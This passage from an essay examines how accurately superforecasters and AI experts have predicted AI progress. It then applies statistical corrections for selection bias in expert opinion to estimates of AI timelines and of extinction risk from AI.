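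The gap in risk estimates also appeared outside AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%, also a gap of more than sevenfold. People who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others too. If people who find the world fragile are more likely to study how it might end, one would expect similar gaps in fields as different as these. But experts in each field could also have learned something alarming from their work.

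Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed few minds on either side. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk, which is an easy mistake if most of one's colleagues share one's worry.

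Some participants blamed the format. One said feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning.

### Early results on benchmarks

An earlier contest also suggested that superforecasters were too cautious about AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how well AI would do on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. A year later the best system solved 50.3% of them, while the forecasters had predicted 12.7%. Experts Steinhardt had talked to informally had also underestimated the progress.

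Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared more groups, this time including himself. He ranked his own forecasts level with those of Metaculus, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. But the tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts against newer Metaculus predictions rather than actual results.

In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that no AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. Around the time of that stage, a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt thought the experts might have done better just because they had noticed Minerva in time. If so, their advantage came from following the field and had little to do with what they believed when they joined it.

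Some insiders also know things that outsiders can't. One person who took part in both contests skipped a question about another benchmark because they had seen the unreleased GPT-4's score on it months before the public did. If other insiders did the same, the scored forecasts understate what people inside the field knew.

### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

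| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
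| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The results surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters much more. The last column can be read as likelihood ratios for the experts' view of AI progress against the superforecasters' view. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and an outsider who began undecided between the two views would become 98% confident in the experts' view. But all four results depended on language models continuing to improve quickly. If we treat them as a single question with a typical ratio of 2.8, the outsider should be only 74% confident.

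The experts did worse on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, but were more accurate only on AI. This fits AI Impacts' argument that optimists about a technology are more likely to become experts on it. Optimists' forecasts look accurate when the technology advances quickly, whether or not their optimism came from knowledge.

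Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Still, an outsider who wants a short-term forecast doesn't always have to decide which group to trust.

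### A longer argument between the two sides

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, to find out why they disagreed. The worried people were all experts, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Since the organisers picked participants because they disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is.

The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

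The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would have an answer by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two sides were closer about the long run. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

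Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that the main remaining disagreements concerned AI's long-term future and which side had the burden of proof. People can already hold different views on the burden of proof when they choose a field, and learning more about AI need not change those views. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

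### Eighteen months of fast progress

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for predictions. In the fifth round, published in February 2026, the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting, a question in which they have a stake. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticized the institute's summary for giving a very different impression from the full answers.

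Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared its forecasts and others with 18 months of events. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and AI had passed them well before then:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
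| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

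Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of Grace's survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

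Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake has much to do with who joins a field, and anyone who extended the newer trend could have avoided the first.

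The people most strongly selected for expecting fast progress may be those behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than humans within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, a rate at which a predicted year of progress takes 16 months. The scenario's forecast of AI company earnings was too low. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

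### What the scores mean for timeline estimates

Groups with more reason to expect fast AI progress mostly forecast it better, up to the point where they expected too much. An outsider who had thrown out the experts' forecasts and kept the superforecasters' would have been less accurate.

This is compatible with strong selection on belief. Suppose a pool of people expects some milestone in 10 years on average, those who joined the field expect it in 5 because of selection alone, and it arrives after 3. A perfect correction for selection would restore the pool's estimate of 10 years and increase the error from two years to seven. Almost everyone in the pool underestimated recent AI progress.

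An outsider should therefore discount insiders' timeline estimates less than selection alone would suggest. How much less is hard to say, because the scored forecasts contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. Benchmarks, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do all depend on the same few companies' models, so a surprise in those models affects every measure at once, as it did for the tournament's four AI questions. Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration.

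Nearly all the forecasts also come from one period in which AI advanced faster than most people expected, so ranking groups by accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by how much progress they predicted. Someone who predicts rapid progress every year would score well in this period even without forecasting skill. If AI had stalled in 2024, the superforecasters would probably have scored better than the experts, who might have done as poorly as they did on hydrogen.

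Checking whether enthusiasts also predicted where little would happen is one way to separate knowledge from enthusiasm. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal, and AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment. This counts in his favour, but it barely distinguishes the groups because most other forecasters expected the same.

Hindsight also affects the choice of groups. The institute recorded its participants' forecasts in advance and has to score all of them. Todd decided which company leaders and scenarios to compare in October 2026, when he already knew how fast AI had progressed. People remember *AI 2027* partly because much of it turned out roughly right, and few would bother to grade an equally bold scenario that had failed immediately. For this reason, the comparison between experts and superforecasters is more trustworthy than Todd's verdict on company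 leaders, even though it covers fewer surprises.

### Why the scores reveal less about extinction

One aim of the tournament was to test whether accurate short-term forecasters take a particular view of long-term risk, and so far they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero. Worried people were about as accurate as unworried ones, so their record gives an outsider no reason to move towards either side.

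The choice of questions may partly explain why forecast scores do little to resolve the disagreement over extinction risk from AI. The people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-term indicators but disagreed about extinction. When both groups make the same forecast for 2030, the outcome has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely favors either view, however accurate the forecast was.

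Sceptics who were wrong about timelines should raise their estimate of AI risk a little. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Accepting that AGI would arrive by then would therefore more than quadruple their estimate, but leave it well below the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and none of the scored questions tested that.

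Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so the tournament also used a substitute measure, which was how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean that better judges worry less, but the measure may also favour moderate views whether or not they are correct, because people with typical opinions can predict others' forecasts fairly well by assuming that everyone agrees with them.

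Forecasts from tournament participants on both sides of the AI debate will be tested again in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The median forecast was 9% among the five AI experts who answered and 1% among the superforecasters. A declaration would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but the absence of one would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to 1, since both groups thought a declaration unlikely. The questions about extinction by 2030 will be even less informative, because nearly everyone gave it a tiny chance and will score almost the same if humanity survives.

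## Statistical methods for adjusting a filtered group

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so an outsider using specialists' long-range estimates has to correct them with other information. Several methods that statisticians and economists use for incomplete samples can be applied to a research field. Weighting, Heckman's model, Manski's bounds and sensitivity analysis all estimate the average opinion of the whole pool the specialists came from. Other methods use what specialists have learned, or how accurate they have been, to try to estimate whether the claim is true.

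### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Survey statisticians often correct for missing people by giving extra weight to the respondents who resemble them. If a person had a chance *p* of ending up in the sample and gave the answer *y*, the corrected average is

(sum of *y*/*p* over the sample) / (sum of 1/*p* over the sample)

In *inverse-probability weighting*, a person who had a 5% chance of inclusion counts as 20 people, because about 19 others like them are missing.

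In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people, 200 believers give a claim a credence of 50% and 800 doubters give it 5%, so the average is 14%. If half of the believers and 5% of the doubters join the field, it has 100 believers and 40 doubters, and its average is 37%. Counting each believer as 2 people and each doubter as 20 brings the average back to 14%.

The analyst rarely knows people's chances of responding and has to estimate them from characteristics recorded for everyone, such as age and education. According to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), this works only if people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to respond whatever their answer would be. Selection on belief breaks that condition. If the believers and doubters in the example have the same ages and degrees, everyone gets the same weight and the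 average stays at 37%.

Everyone in the pool must also have some chance of inclusion. If no doubters join, the sample contains only people at 50%, so any weighting gives an average of 50%. Very small chances of inclusion make the estimate unstable. If 0.5% of doubters join, we would expect four of them, each representing 200 people. With two doubters instead of four, the weighted average is 20%, and with six it is 11%. An analyst can make this instability worse by weighting on characteristics that predict who responds but are unrelated to the answers.

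Vaccination surveys can test how well weighting works, because health authorities know roughly how many people were vaccinated. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared German surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic with official figures. Weights generally improved the estimates, but the typical weighted survey was still wrong by 9.8 percentage points for people aged 18 to 59 and by 6.2 points for older people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports larger errors in India, where a weighted survey with a typical sample of 25,000 overstated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average. A survey about a tenth of that size overstated it by 14 points. Some respondents may also have misreported their vaccinations, which weighting can't fix.

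Newer models allow a person's answer to affect whether they take part. In *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024), the chance of taking part depends on both a person's recorded characteristics and their answer, and a number called γ measures the effect of the answer. If γ is zero, ordinary weighting is enough. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate γ, which requires a separate representative survey of the characteristics and an assumption about how the answers are distributed. The model still assumes that everyone has some chance of taking part.

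Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, applied a related correction to the political opinions of Twitter users. Their estimates for the 2020 US presidential election were about as accurate as those of the polling site FiveThirtyEight. They could check their correction against the election result, but people who correct a poll of specialists seldom learn what the rest of the pool thinks.

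### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed his model in the 1970s for problems such as estimating what people could earn when only those with jobs have observable wages. An analyst can use it to estimate a pool's average opinion without surveying the people who stayed out, as long as the analyst knows who could have joined.

In the model, people join if *c* + *u* is above zero. Here *c* covers the influences on joining that the analyst can observe, and *u* covers all the others and follows a standard bell curve. If the pool's average estimate is *m*, the members' average is

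*m* + *b* × φ(*c*)/Φ(*c*)

where *b* is negative if the unobserved reasons for joining go with low estimates and positive if they go with high ones. The symbols φ and Φ mean the same as in the earlier model of timeline estimates, which is the special case where a person's estimate alone decides whether they join.

A single average isn't enough to estimate both *m* and *b*. The analyst also needs something that affects entry but not belief. Suppose a foundation offers research fellowships by lottery. Half of the people who get an offer join the field, and 16% of those without one join. The ratio φ/Φ is then 0.80 for the first group and 1.53 for the second. On joining, entrants with an offer expect a milestone in 19.4 years on average, and entrants without one expect it in 14.3 years. The averages differ by 5.1 years and the ratios by 0.73, so *b* is about −7 years. The pool's average is therefore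 19.4 + 7 × 0.80, or 25 years.

Few foundations hold lotteries, so a real study would need a substitute. A hiring freeze in the year someone graduates may be the best candidate, since it keeps people out of a field for reasons unrelated to its central claim. But small fields have few entrants in any one year, and people who join despite a freeze may be unusual in other ways. A supervisor in the subject at the local university also makes entry easier, but may change students' beliefs. Researchers could instead compare people who narrowly won a fellowship with people who narrowly missed it. But both groups would have applied, and the decision to apply may already depend on belief.

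A modest effect on belief can distort the estimate. If the fellowship's publicity makes people with an offer expect the milestone two years sooner, their average falls to 17.4 years, and the same calculation puts the pool's average at about 21 years instead of 25. Without a variable of this kind, statistical software will often still produce an estimate, but one that depends on the assumption that *u* and people's opinions follow bell curves.

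### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski took the opposite approach and asked what follows if we assume nothing about the missing people. Their average credence must be somewhere between 0% and 100%. If a share *s* of the pool has an average credence of *a*, the pool's average is therefore between

*s* × *a* and *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*)

If we observe 31% of the pool and their average answer is 40%, the average for the whole pool lies between 0.31 × 0.40 = 12%, if everyone else would answer 0%, and 12% + 69% = 81%, if everyone else would answer 100%. These limits hold no matter how people chose the field, provided that the 31% figure is right and the members answer honestly.

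The distance between the limits always equals the missing share, so the method gives almost no information when the field is a small part of the pool. If the same members were only 1% of the pool, the pool's average could be anything from 0.4% to 99.4%.

The analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions and showing the effect of each. If outsiders are on average no more convinced than members, the upper limit in the example falls from 81% to 40%. If a survey also establishes that the outsiders' average is at most 10%, the pool's average must be between 12% and 19%.

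Dates are harder to bound because they have no latest possible value, so a few missing people could raise the average without limit. An analyst can still bound the share of people who expect an event by a certain year. If 60% of the members in the example expect it by 2040, between 19% and 88% of the whole pool do.

### Varying the strength of selection

Analysts who can't estimate the strength of selection can still try a range of values and see when their conclusion changes. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. One example is the earlier calculation that the AI authors' median would drop below 5% if worried researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond.

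Suppose a field has 60 believers with a credence of 50% and 40 doubters with a credence of 5%, and that believers were *k* times as likely to join. The believers' share of the pool is then

(60/*k*) / (60/*k* + 40)

The members' average is 32%, and the pool's average depends on *k*:

| How many times as likely believers were to join | Believers' share of the pool | Pool's average credence |
|---|---|---|
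| 1 | 60% | 32% |
| 2 | 43% | 24% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 12 | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 7% | 8% |

If an outsider wants to know whether the pool's average is above 10%, the answer changes when *k* reaches 12. Selection that strong is possible, since theists were about 15 times as likely as atheists to work in the philosophy of religion. For astrobiologists and life beyond Earth, *k* seems to be close to 1. An analyst studying an unfamiliar field could reasonably use these two cases as the ends of the range for *k*, and would then have to report that the conclusion is uncertain.

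The method requires only the members' answers and a plausible range for *k*. Analysts should choose the range before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that supports the conclusion they prefer. The method can't restore views missing from the group. The average in the example never falls below 5% for any *k*, even if most of the pool would give the claim one chance in a million.

### Using change since entry

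So far the corrections have ignored anything the members learned after joining. Suppose they joined with a credence of 30% and now hold 50%. Their odds have risen from 3 to 7 to even odds, so their later evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, or 2.33. An outsider can apply this factor to the pool's average:

adjusted odds = pool's odds × (specialists' odds now / specialists' odds on joining)

If the pool's average credence is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, multiplying the odds by 2.33 gives a credence of about 11%. That is much less than the specialists' 50%, but more than twice the pool's average.

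In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2008) provides a theoretical basis for the formula. He proves that a group can combine its members' private evidence without anyone describing it, if each member reports their credences from before and after seeing their own evidence. Present credences alone are not enough. If two people with independent evidence both say 75%, the combined answer is 90% if both began at 50%, but only 50% if both began at 90%.

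Dietrich's basic formula multiplies the odds by one factor per member, because it assumes their evidence is independent once we know whether the claim is true. With ten specialists who each moved from 30% to 50%, it would raise the pool's 5% to 99.6%. If all ten changed their minds because of the same paper, the 5% should rise only to 11%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) similarly conclude in *Every pooling rule has its world* that multiplying odds is correct for independent evidence if the shared prior counts only once, while a geometric average of the odds is correct when everyone reports the same evidence. Specialists in one field read much the same literature, so a single factor is usually closer to the truth than one factor per person.

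The formula also assumes that the specialists' entry beliefs did not reflect evidence that the rest of the pool lacked. If they started at 30% because they had noticed a real warning sign that others missed, the outsider should count that sign too and end at 50%. The adjusted figure of 11% is right only if the gap between 5% and 30% came from temperament or error.

Specialists must also have learned without bias. People who joined as believers may look mainly for supporting evidence or judge it too generously, which will raise their credence even if the claim is false. This bias can't easily explain why some philosophers of religion changed sides.

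Specialists may also misremember what they believed when they entered the field. Suppose they now remember their entry belief as 40% instead of 30%, perhaps because they assume they always thought roughly what they think today. The factor then falls to 1.5 and the adjusted figure to 7%. Recording applicants' credences, as Shulman's test requires, would avoid this problem.

The method has to include the people who left. For example, suppose 100 people join, each giving the claim a 30% probability. Sixty rise to 50% and stay, while 40 fall to 10% and leave. The odds rose by a factor of 2.33 among those who stayed and fell to about a quarter of their earlier value among those who left. If everyone saw the same evidence and judged it with some error, the geometric average of the 100 factors, 0.97, is a reasonable summary. The pool's 5% should therefore barely change, whereas using a survey of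 current members alone would raise it to 11%.

Researchers should also calculate each person's factor before averaging. If half the members went from 10% to 30% and the other half from 50% to 70%, the averages are again 30% and 50%. But the individual factors are 3.86 and 2.33, and their geometric average is 3, so the adjusted figure is 14% instead of 11%.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022), statisticians who study forensic evidence, object to an outsider multiplying their own odds by someone else's likelihood ratio. Forensic experts often give courts such a ratio. Lund and Iyer think a juror should treat the expert's number as a piece of evidence and ask how likely the expert would have been to report it if the claim were true and if it were false.

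For example, suppose specialists in fields like this one report a similar rise in credence 80% of the time when the central claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The outsider's factor is 80/60, or 1.33, and the pool's 5% becomes less than 7%. Dietrich avoids this problem by assuming that the group accepts each member's reading of their own evidence, since other people may be unable to judge it. Lund and Iyer would rather give outsiders performance data, such as how often glass analysts make mistakes in 100 blind tests. Most research fields have no such data about their central claims, which is a good reason to treat the 2.33 with caution and usually move it towards 1.

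### Treating expert reports as data

Lund and Iyer's advice belongs to an older tradition, in which the outsider treats an expert's report as an observation and updates on it by Bayes' rule. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, traces this tradition to Peter Morris, who in 1974 compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment.

When the report is a number, a common model is

report = truth + bias + error

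where the bias affects all the experts in a group and the error is each person's own. Suppose an outsider expects some milestone in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 10. The outsider thinks that experts lean 5 years early because of who joins the field, but is unsure of this figure by a standard deviation of 5 years. Each expert's own error has a standard deviation of 10.

If one expert says 10 years, the outsider first corrects this to 15. The variance of the corrected report is 5² + 10² = 125, compared with 100 for the outsider's own estimate. Weighting each estimate by one over its variance gives a combined estimate of 20.6 years.

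If 100 experts say 10 years on average, their individual errors mostly cancel, but uncertainty about their shared bias remains. The variance of the corrected average is 25 + 100/100 = 26, and the outsider should now expect the milestone in 17.1 years. An outsider who was certain of the bias would expect it in 15.1 years.

In the example, any two experts' total errors have a correlation of 0.2. Measured by variance, the 100 experts are therefore equivalent to only 125/26, or about 4.8, independent ones. The limit is one divided by the correlation, so even a million experts would be equivalent to fewer than five. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed that this kind of limit applies whenever experts' errors are correlated.

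The answer depends heavily on the assumed bias. The result would be 13.1 years if the outsider thought the 100 experts had no bias on average, and 21 years if the expected bias were 10 years. The best way to estimate the bias is from earlier forecasts on similar questions, but a field may not have any. Dietrich makes a related criticism of Morris's approach, that it is unclear where a group would get the necessary probabilities and that agreeing on them could be harder than combining the original opinions.

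### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that replaces the outsider's judgment of each expert with a test. The analyst asks experts some questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity they usually give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then scores the experts on calibration (how well their stated probabilities match what happens) and on information (how narrow their ranges are):

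weight ∝ calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, while another scores 0.05 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5 and 0.1, so the experts' weights are 83% and 17%. If the first gives a catastrophe a probability of 5% and the second gives it 40%, the weighted average is 11%, compared with 22.5% if the two experts counted equally.

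Any method will look good if it is tested on the same questions used to set its weights. Clemen therefore left out one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and checked the prediction for the missing one. Performance weights showed no reliable advantage over equal weights. Later and larger tests, including one by Abigail Colson and Cooke, were more favourable to performance weights. Most of these studies concerned engineering, health and environmental risks, and the test questions were close to the experts' daily work.

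*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* proves that, for a broad family of pooling rules, an analyst who sees enough scored questions can learn weights that do almost as well as the best fixed weights. This guarantee covers only scored questions, which usually don't include a field's central claim.

Knowing about the weights can also change what experts say. Valsecchi describes a model by Bayarri and DeGroot in which experts want to increase their future influence. An expert with almost no weight does best by putting all the probability on one outcome, because only a spectacular success would help. An expert who already has nearly all the weight avoids dramatic forecasts.

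Some forecasters adjust the combined estimate as well as the weights. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which moving the group's average further from 50% improved its scores. This makes sense if each person holds only part of the evidence, but in a group selected on belief it can exaggerate the shared bias. If a field's members average 70% mainly because doubters stayed out, the adjustment might raise the estimate to 80% when it should be lowered.

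Performance weights have a similar limitation, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates in the group. If every expert's estimate is too high, giving more weight to the most accurate experts can reduce the error but not remove it. Weights also help only if accuracy on the test questions is related to opinion on the main one. In the existential risk tournament the two were barely related, so weighting participants by accuracy would have changed their average estimates of long-term risk very little.

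## Adjusting AI timeline and risk estimates step by step

An outsider can combine these methods to adjust one recent timeline estimate and one recent risk estimate. Some of the numbers come from published surveys and forecasts. Nobody has measured the others, such as how much of the specialists' early belief came from real evidence, so they are labeled "assumed".

### A timeline for AI that can do all white-collar work

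On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Their median dates were therefore about 1.1 years away. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and few people would join it unless they already thought such dates were plausible.

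No survey covers everyone who could have joined. The nearest substitute is probably the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave to a similar question in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050.

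That date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on AGI arriving this century reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date to use is about 2057, or 31 years away.

The two questions still differ. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals, but the system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The panel was also forecasting when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that, for another of the panel's questions, predicting what panelists will say can give a different number from predicting the event, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Lifland and colleagues assume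 that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The calculation below assumes that these differences cancel out.

The next step is to add back what the specialists have learned. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The panel answered before METR's report. Assuming that the panel's 31-year estimate was based on the old pace and that the doubled pace lasts, the wait falls to 15.5 years, ending in 2042. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, which would give dates from 2050 to 2037.

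Halving the wait roughly matches how one of the specialists changed his estimate. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. After METR's report, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027.

The six authors should not count as six separate sources, since METR's report was their main influence. An outsider who halved the panel's 31 years once for each author would end up expecting full automation in six months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who revised their timelines because of the same report. Mowshowitz complains that they should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If he is right, part of the sudden change was overdue, and METR's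 report contained less new evidence than the size of the change suggests.

The panel's adjusted wait of 15.5 years is still 14 times the specialists' 1.1 years. Some of this gap probably comes from temperament and some from evidence that the specialists noticed or understood before other people did. If *share* is the part of the gap that comes from evidence, measured on a scale of ratios, then

adjusted wait = 15.5 years × (1.1/15.5)^share

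Scored forecasts suggest that the share is fairly high for the pace of AI. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose members mostly expected human-level AI by 2040 and worried about its consequences. Their median forecast for 2025 was about right on most benchmarks related to AI research.

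An assumed share of 50% gives a date at the start of 2031, and 100% gives the start of 2028. The record of *AI 2027* provides a rough check. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 75% as fast as their scenario predicted. If we assume their new forecast is too fast by the same factor, the wait is 1.5 years instead of 1.1, and the date is mid-2028. Mowshowitz also thinks they have moved slightly too far, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

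### A risk estimate for extinction or disempowerment

The most recent risk estimate from a strongly selected group comes from the Summit on Existential Security, where the median guest gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. People who think such a catastrophe is very unlikely are seldom invited.

An outsider has to remove the other causes to get a figure for AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert attributed 67% of this risk to AI if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Assuming two-thirds of the guests' risk comes from AI, their 25% becomes 17%, or odds of 1 to 5.

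The AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey are the best available pool, because they answered a question with similar wording. Their median answer was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. According to AI Impacts, some of them received a version limited to the next 100 years, and that version is even closer to the summit's question.

The guests' odds are 3.8 times the authors'. Selection could easily produce a gap this large, since the self-selected audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median of about 50%, or odds 19 times the authors'.

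Nobody recorded what the summit's guests believed when they entered the field. Suppose that the evidence they have seen since then multiplied their odds by 1.5 (assumed). Their entry odds were then 2.53 times the authors' odds, and

adjusted odds = (1/19) × 1.5 × 2.53^share

The factor of 1.5 appears only once because the guests read much the same research and one another's essays.

It is uncertain even whether this factor should raise or lower the estimate. In essays written for the summit, some guests argued that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models were seriously misaligned, meaning their goals differ from what their developers intended. If we assume that the evidence since entry halved the guests' odds and that their entry beliefs reflected no real evidence, the outsider should end at about 3%, below the authors'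 5%.

The share is also much harder to estimate for risk than for timelines, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction. An outsider can't rule out any value from 0% to 100%. With the factor of 1.5, this gives a range of 7% to 17%. The range extends down to 3% if we allow for reassuring evidence.

The starting estimate also depends on the choice of pool. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An outsider who expects rapid progress and uses this panel as the pool would start at 10%, twice the AI authors' figure. However, the panel's question includes catastrophes from which humanity recovers and excludes a permanent loss of control that kills few people.

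### From pure noise to strong truth-tracking

The table applies both formulas. All of its results also depend on the other assumed numbers above.

| Assumed share of the gap that comes from evidence | AI can do all white-collar work | AI causes extinction or disempowerment by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pure noise) | 2042 | 7% |
| 25% | Late 2034 | 9% |
| 50% | Start of 2031 | 11% |
| 75% | Start of 2029 | 14% |
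| 100% (strong truth-tracking) | Start of 2028 | 17% |
| 125% (specialists hold separate evidence) | Mid-2027 | 20% |
| *Specialists' own estimate* | *Start of 2028* | *17%* |

The discount is large in the pure noise row, where the outsider keeps only what the specialists learned after joining. The discount disappears when the share is 100%. Above 100% it reverses, so the outsider should expect AI sooner, or think it more dangerous, than a typical specialist does. This can happen when each specialist joined because of a different warning sign. Their combined evidence is then stronger than any one specialist's, unless many other people looked for such signs and found none.

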